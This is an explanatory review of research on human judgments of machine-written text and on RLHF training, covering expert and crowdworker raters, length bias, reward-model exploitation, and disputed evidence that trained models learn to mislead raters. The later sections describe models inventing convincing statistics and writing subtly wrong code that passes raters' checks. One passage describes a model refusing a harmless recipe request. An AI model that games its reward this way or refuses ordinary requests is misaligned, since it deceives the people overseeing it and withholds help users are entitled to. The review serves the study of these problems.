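Interest in the task can also motivate people to read carefully. *STORIUM* collected judgments from people who were already writing stories on a website of the same name and could use the system's text in their own work, so they had a reason to notice whether a passage fit. But interest did not always make them selective. Some treated the system as a curiosity and built whole stories from its unedited text.

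### What subject knowledge adds

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge form more than content. It also cites a study in which linguists and crowdworkers barely agreed. Another study found that crowdworkers struggled to judge whether a text was useful or repetitive, but that researchers could use their judgments of other qualities if they interpreted the results carefully.

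In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, from biology to law, to see what people with subject knowledge look for in answers. Each had at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. They compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. Some pairs had two human-written answers, while others had one from a person and one from GPT-3, an early large language model.

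The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. At $3.25 per question, they earned between $6.50 and $13 an hour, so high pay does not explain their care.

Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. The experts chose an answer for its completeness in 12 explanations, and the crowdworkers did so in 6. The crowdworkers more often chose an answer for being concise or specific. Both groups most often chose the answer that was easier to understand.

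These counts are weak evidence about the effect of knowledge, because the two groups also differed in other ways. They judged different questions, and the crowdworkers could consult documents that WebGPT had found. Only the experts had to explain their choices, and they wrote about three times as much. Relative to the length of their explanations, the experts mentioned accuracy less often than the crowdworkers did. The experts' longer explanations can't account for the crowdworkers' greater attention to conciseness and detail, but the different questions might.

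Some explanations show more clearly how an expert's knowledge helps. An expert comparing two answers about whether the body absorbs blood clots objected that one was wrong about blood thinners, which do not break clots down. A crowdworker would have caught this error only if one of the documents covered it.

An expert can also prefer an answer because it looks more complete. Another question was why people go bald on top but not at the sides. GPT-3's answer gave two causes, a hormone and the top of the head's greater exposure to the sun, while a Reddit user's gave only one, tension in the scalp. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer for covering both hormonal and environmental causes, then wrote that 95% of cases are hereditary. If so, the part about the sun added little, but it made the answer look more thorough.

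On average across fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answers to popular human ones 62% of the time. The figure was 90% in law and economics and 24% in history, but the law figure comes from one person judging ten pairs. The human answers in history were unusually long, at 356 words on average.

Length also predicted the experts' choices overall, and did so better than it predicted the WebGPT crowdworkers' choices. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts 68% of the time. It would have matched the crowdworkers 52% of the time when one answer was human and 57% when both came from models. The experts said that they valued completeness, so their preference for longer answers doesn't prove a bias.

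MultiPref has a better design for comparing the groups. Two of the four raters for each pair were experts and two were crowdworkers, so researchers can see where the groups differ on the same texts. But a majority vote can hide those differences, because it produces a tie when both experts prefer one response and both crowdworkers prefer the other. *ResponseRank*, which trained reward models on this dataset, left out ties, so its training data may have excluded the pairs on which expert knowledge mattered most.

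Knowledge can also be too general for the task. The developers who missed most of the security differences between programs were experienced programmers, but not necessarily security specialists.

### Lawyers and longer documents

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged legal documents. Eleven worked at two large US firms and took part through their firms' unpaid-work programs. The other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company.

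The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels of quality for each of 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Its instructions were to do excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. A lawyer compared three documents in pairs on some tasks, and on others scored each document with a rubric, a list of specific points written by legal experts.

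When the lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored each document with a rubric, the one meant to be better got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparing a pair took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one document took 4.7.

Pooling the judgments made comparison look even better. If 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. With 11 to 23 judgments for each pair of quality levels on a task, the pooled comparisons recovered the intended order 91% of the time, compared with 57% for rubric scores.

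But the document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, and an excellent document was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. Pooling the lawyers' judgments would therefore have recovered the intended order even if they had simply tended to prefer longer documents.

Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 revised pairs. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the original had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. The lawyers had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but only 43.7% of the time in the revised ones.

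To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helped the excellent document as much as being shorter hurt it:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Here L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. About two thirds of the original 20-point advantage was therefore associated with length, and the excellent document would have won 57% of the time at equal length. The estimate is imprecise, and the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

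Yang and colleagues caution that this does not prove a bias. A longer legal document may cover more exceptions, and the model may have added useful analysis when it rewrote the weaker documents.

The rubric scores give some reason to doubt that the longer documents contained much more of what lawyers need. On a typical point, an excellent and an intermediate document received the same score 75.4% of the time. The excellent one scored higher 14.1% of the time and lower 10.5%. The rubrics may have missed qualities such as good judgment. But in a sample of five rubrics, most points concerned the six intended qualities, mainly completeness, and a document twice as long should have done better on that. Part of the advantage of comparison over rubrics may be that it detects length better.

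The lawyers also had little time to weigh the extra material. The reported ratios and differences in length suggest that even the intermediate documents were roughly a thousand words long. Each lawyer compared three documents in three pairs, so the second comparison included only one new document and the third included none. But even to read one new document in 1.9 minutes, a lawyer would have to read more than 500 words a minute.

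A larger difference in length also didn't make the lawyers much more likely to choose the longer document. They chose the better, and nearly always longer, document 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in length and 66% in the quarter with the largest. This would make sense if they noticed which document was longer without paying much attention to how much it added.

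More experienced lawyers were less likely to choose the document meant to be better:

| Years of practice | Number of lawyers | Chose the document meant to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% |
| 4 to 7 | 14 | 74.3% |
| 8 to 11 | 15 | 67.5% |
| 12 to 15 | 7 | 68.6% |
| 16 to 19 | 3 | 63.7% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% |

Senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, wanted shorter documents from junior colleagues, or read less carefully. Quality and length were so closely correlated that the figures can't distinguish these explanations, and some of the groups are very small.

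In these two studies, the experts' judgments tracked length when they had to give one overall verdict on texts with many merits and faults. In the blood-clot example, by contrast, one false statement was enough to count against an answer. Experts may therefore rely less on surface features when researchers ask them about specific errors, although neither study tested this directly.

### Experts who disagree with each other and themselves

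Xu and colleagues found that two experts in the same field chose the same answer about 80% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They attributed the disagreement to different values, not mistakes. Each of these figures comes from only two or three people, so the differences between fields may reflect the individual experts rather than their fields.

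The lawyers agreed much less. When two of them compared the same two quality levels on the same task, they favored the same level 55.3% of the time. Two lawyers who each independently chose the better level 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time, so the lawyers' judgments had little in common beyond a modest preference for the documents meant to be better. But they usually read different versions, and they might have agreed more on identical documents.

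Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to get a language model to predict individual experts' scores. Nine experts from language research and the IT industry had rated six qualities of business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. With no examples of an expert's scores, Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time.

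The researchers then adjusted the model using a few scored examples and information about each expert's background. When they added each expert's description of their own scoring, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by 13 percentage points in one case. It rose for one and did not change for the other.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't fully put into words. If so, it would be hard to turn crowdworkers into experts by giving them the experts' criteria. But the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have made them up to justify their scores. The researchers also tested the descriptions with only one technique, which was designed mainly for changing facts in a model and may have handled general rules badly.

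The model's accuracy was highest on technical validity, averaging 36%, and lowest on innovativeness, at 4%. Lin and colleagues explain that innovativeness depends more on outside knowledge and personal values. But random guessing on even a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time, so the model must have been consistently wrong, perhaps by scoring too generously. Its low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the experts were unpredictable.

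About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. A one-point change also might not affect which of two proposals an expert prefers. But if a larger test gave the same result, some of the disagreement that Xu and colleagues attribute to different values might come from experts scoring inconsistently.

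## What happens when models are trained on these judgments

An expert who scores the same proposal a point higher one month and a point lower another adds random error to the data. Lawyers who favor the longer document regardless of its content would add shared error. The two kinds of error do about the same harm in a single comparison, but their effects differ greatly once researchers train a system on thousands of comparisons.

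### How a shared error grows

Suppose a system answers half of its questions correctly, and sounds confident in 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Confident answers are then right 64% of the time, so raters who can't check the facts have some reason to prefer them. If raters choose the confident answer in 73% of the pairs that differ in tone, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula will learn to score confident answers one point higher.

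Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best result it can reach when a penalty holds the system near its starting point:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, on every question. The assumption here is that training changes only the system's tone, not its knowledge. The researchers then collect new comparisons of the trained system's answers and repeat the process.

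| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that sound confident | 55% | 89% | 98% |
| Wrong answers that sound confident | 40% | 83% | 97% |
| Confident answers that are right | 64% | 53% | 50.5% |

Tone starts as a useful cue but is almost worthless by the end. Raters who still follow it will approve nearly every wrong answer, so the system will appear to have improved a great deal. The numbers are invented, and the second round assumes that the penalty is measured from the newly trained system. Ziegler and colleagues used much weaker penalties for summaries (β was 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit), but in a test with a known reward, their training stopped well short of the optimum.

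If raters instead answer at random in a fifth of the comparisons, the 73% falls to about 68%, and the one-point lead shrinks to 0.78. The reward model still ranks the answers in the same order, so training moves the system in the same direction but not as far. Researchers can compensate by lowering β to 0.39 and can collect more comparisons to estimate the scores precisely. When raters share an error, lowering β makes the problem worse, and collecting more comparisons only gives researchers a more precise estimate of the raters' bias.

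Citations could become this kind of cue. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced unless they check, which it calls "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip".

Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality, stopped being useful once a system was trained on raters' choices. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. It agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from systems trained only to imitate people, but about 50% of the time on summaries from the system trained on raters' choices. That system wasn't trained to raise its ROUGE score, so a measure can stop working even when it isn't the training target.

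### Errors that raters can catch

A reward model also makes mistakes that its raters wouldn't, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. To see what happens when training exploits these mistakes, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization models against an early reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the starting model. Raters compared the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains while raters liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

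Here the raters noticed the problem, so comparisons of the bad summaries could have corrected the reward model. More comparisons of the old kind would have helped less, since doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. When raters share the reward model's mistake, they have no reason to object to the new text.

### Length after training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They trained language models on three sets of preferences: raters' judgments of WebGPT's answers, upvotes on a technical question site, and pairs of good and bad replies that a language model wrote on instruction. After training, they sorted the answers into groups of similar length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group. With the WebGPT preferences, the reward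 rose by 0.82 points overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

| Source of preferences | Average length before training | Average length after | Share of reward gain left at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's raters | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Upvotes | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| A language model | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27.2% |

The 2% is a rough estimate, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger penalty, which kept the average to 120 tokens, the share was 15.1%. The upvote figure may be high because those answers were already close to the length limit, so training had less room to lengthen them.

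As the figures from Xu and colleagues showed, WebGPT's raters only slightly preferred longer answers. Yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and training a model to maximize those scores more than doubled the length of its answers. The reward model may have relied on length because it had learned little else. It predicted 61.5% of the raters' choices, but only 52.6%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers balanced the training data by length. If balancing meant discarding some comparisons, the smaller dataset may explain part of that drop.

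Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a simple rule that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. On WebGPT's questions, the system trained with this rule beat the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained with the reward model. In the other two settings, the rule did slightly better than the reward model. Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, so the results don't show what human raters would have chosen.

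Greater length also can't fully explain why the rule worked. Its answers for WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, only 18 more than before training. The longest of eight answers from the untrained system averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from normal text pushed the system toward more descriptive answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reward model added little than that judges will reward any extra words.

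### Tone after training

The evidence on tone is thinner. Hosking and colleagues compared several language models and found that Llama 2, trained with reinforcement learning on a large set of human preferences, sounded more assertive than the others at the same rated quality. They call the result preliminary because the models differed in other ways, including size. Command, another of the models, was also trained on preference scores, but by a different method.

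Training on preferences can also make models more cautious. Llama 2, in its ordinary style, answered a question about how to make sloe gin with a warning that making the drink at home might be illegal or harmful, and gave no recipe.

### Raters' accuracy before and after training

Answers can be longer or more assertive without misleading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether people were misled, by measuring how often they approved wrong answers before and after the model was trained.

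In the first task, a system chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it twice, once with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and once with a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide which answer was correct. Each person had three minutes and could consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so finishing one in that time would have meant reading more than 1,200 words a minute.

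In the second task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They based this on a pilot in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

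| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly increased how often the outputs were correct. In the first row, raters did worse than chance, although they earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. They put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

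Both versions of the question-answering system invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming system wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people looked for first. One of these programs passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained system's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters found its fault easily because the fault was in a clearly separate function.

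### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of its result. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval can give a system an incentive to mislead.

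One possible problem with Wen and colleagues' study is that the system may not have received the passage during training. Their paper lists the question and answer options as training inputs, but not the passage. Without it, the system could only have guessed at most answers, and arguing better would have been the easiest way to earn more reward. The paper may have just left the passage off the list, since some of the system's arguments quote it accurately. The researchers also report that the system gave more correct answers when they rewarded it for correctness, so it must have been able to improve to some extent.

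The programming result has a different weakness. The researchers wrote the shortcut into the reward themselves, so the system did not learn it from raters' choices. They defend the rule by showing that it correlated fairly well with people's judgments, at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's and 0.49 for the full set of tests.

The bugs were in how the researchers trained the systems. People still approved far more wrong outputs from the trained systems, given the same time and tools. The study is therefore still good evidence that a system can become more misleading to careful raters without becoming more accurate. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect, or of how large the effect would be.

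### Solutions that are hard to check

Text can become harder to judge even when no rater takes part in the training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it worked each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible.

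Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They could reliably judge solutions from the start of training, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. The decline was greatest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded their own systems for true correctness, false approvals rose much less than with the other rewards. The two findings are compatible because a reward for correctness alone encourages neither good explanations nor persuasive wrong answers. On the reading questions, the system's arguments remained unconvincing, so people often marked themselves as unsure.

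Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable. They trained a much smaller model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and rewarded the large model for right solutions that convinced the small one. They also had the large model write convincing wrong solutions, and used these to make the small model harder to fool. After several rounds, contractors judged the solutions meant to be correct as accurately as they had judged solutions from the start of training. The large model solved many more problems than at the start, but fewer than the version trained only for correctness.

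Solutions that were clear to a small model were also clear to people, which the researchers had not expected. But the method needs problems with known answers, and summaries and advice rarely have them. The contractors also became worse at spotting the deliberately wrong solutions over the rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

### Collecting labels during training or in batches

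Researchers in the 2017 clip experiments concluded that people needed to keep judging new clips throughout training. When a reward model learned only from clips made at the beginning of training, it captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Raters had no chance to mark such volleys down because the early clips didn't show any.

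For text, the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training depended on the task. Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. When the goal was a happy or vividly descriptive continuation of a story, raters liked the results no better than those of a system trained only on early comparisons. For summaries, they preferred the system that had received new comparisons 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% of the time on news articles. Those figures come from the results table, but the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit and does not explain the difference.

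The gain in summaries is hard to interpret because the same pool of raters supplied the training data and judged the final systems. If many of them checked mainly for copied sentences, new comparisons would have taught the system to do better on that check. On Reddit posts, the average ROUGE score hardly differed between the two systems (11.2 and 11.1). On news it was three points higher with new comparisons, though the researchers warn that this could be noise. Some of the improvement was probably real, since the researchers noticed that the system without new comparisons often wrote inaccurate summaries.

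Continuous collection also made poor ratings harder to catch. It complicated the software too, since a bug in data collection, the reward model or the reinforcement learning could stop the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead. After each batch, researchers train the reward model, keep it fixed while they train the system, and then collect the next batch from the system's new outputs.

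Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach the following year. They also began training their raters closely, so we can't tell from the study how much the batches contributed to the higher agreement.

Both schedules let raters see what the system has learned to do, which corrects mistakes that the reward model makes and the raters don't. They don't correct a habit that the raters share, because each new set of comparisons will contain it again. But collecting comparisons in batches gives researchers time to look for such a habit before they train on it.

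### Reward models in 2026

Most of these experiments are old by the standards of the field. Wen and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues also used small models, with about seven billion parameters. The effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

The underlying biases remain, however. *One Bias After Another* tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. It also found two problems new to the researchers: a preference for the style of particular language models and sensitivity to the order in which answers appear. The tests examined only the reward models, so they show what a system could gain by exploiting them, but not how far current systems do so.

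The paper also proposes a correction that researchers can apply to a finished reward model. It reduced the simpler biases without otherwise making the scores worse, and it needed few labeled examples. But researchers must first know which bias they want to remove. Length is easy to measure, but an invented statistic may convince both the researchers and the raters. Wen and colleagues make the same point about developers who spot-check a few outputs to see whether a system has improved.
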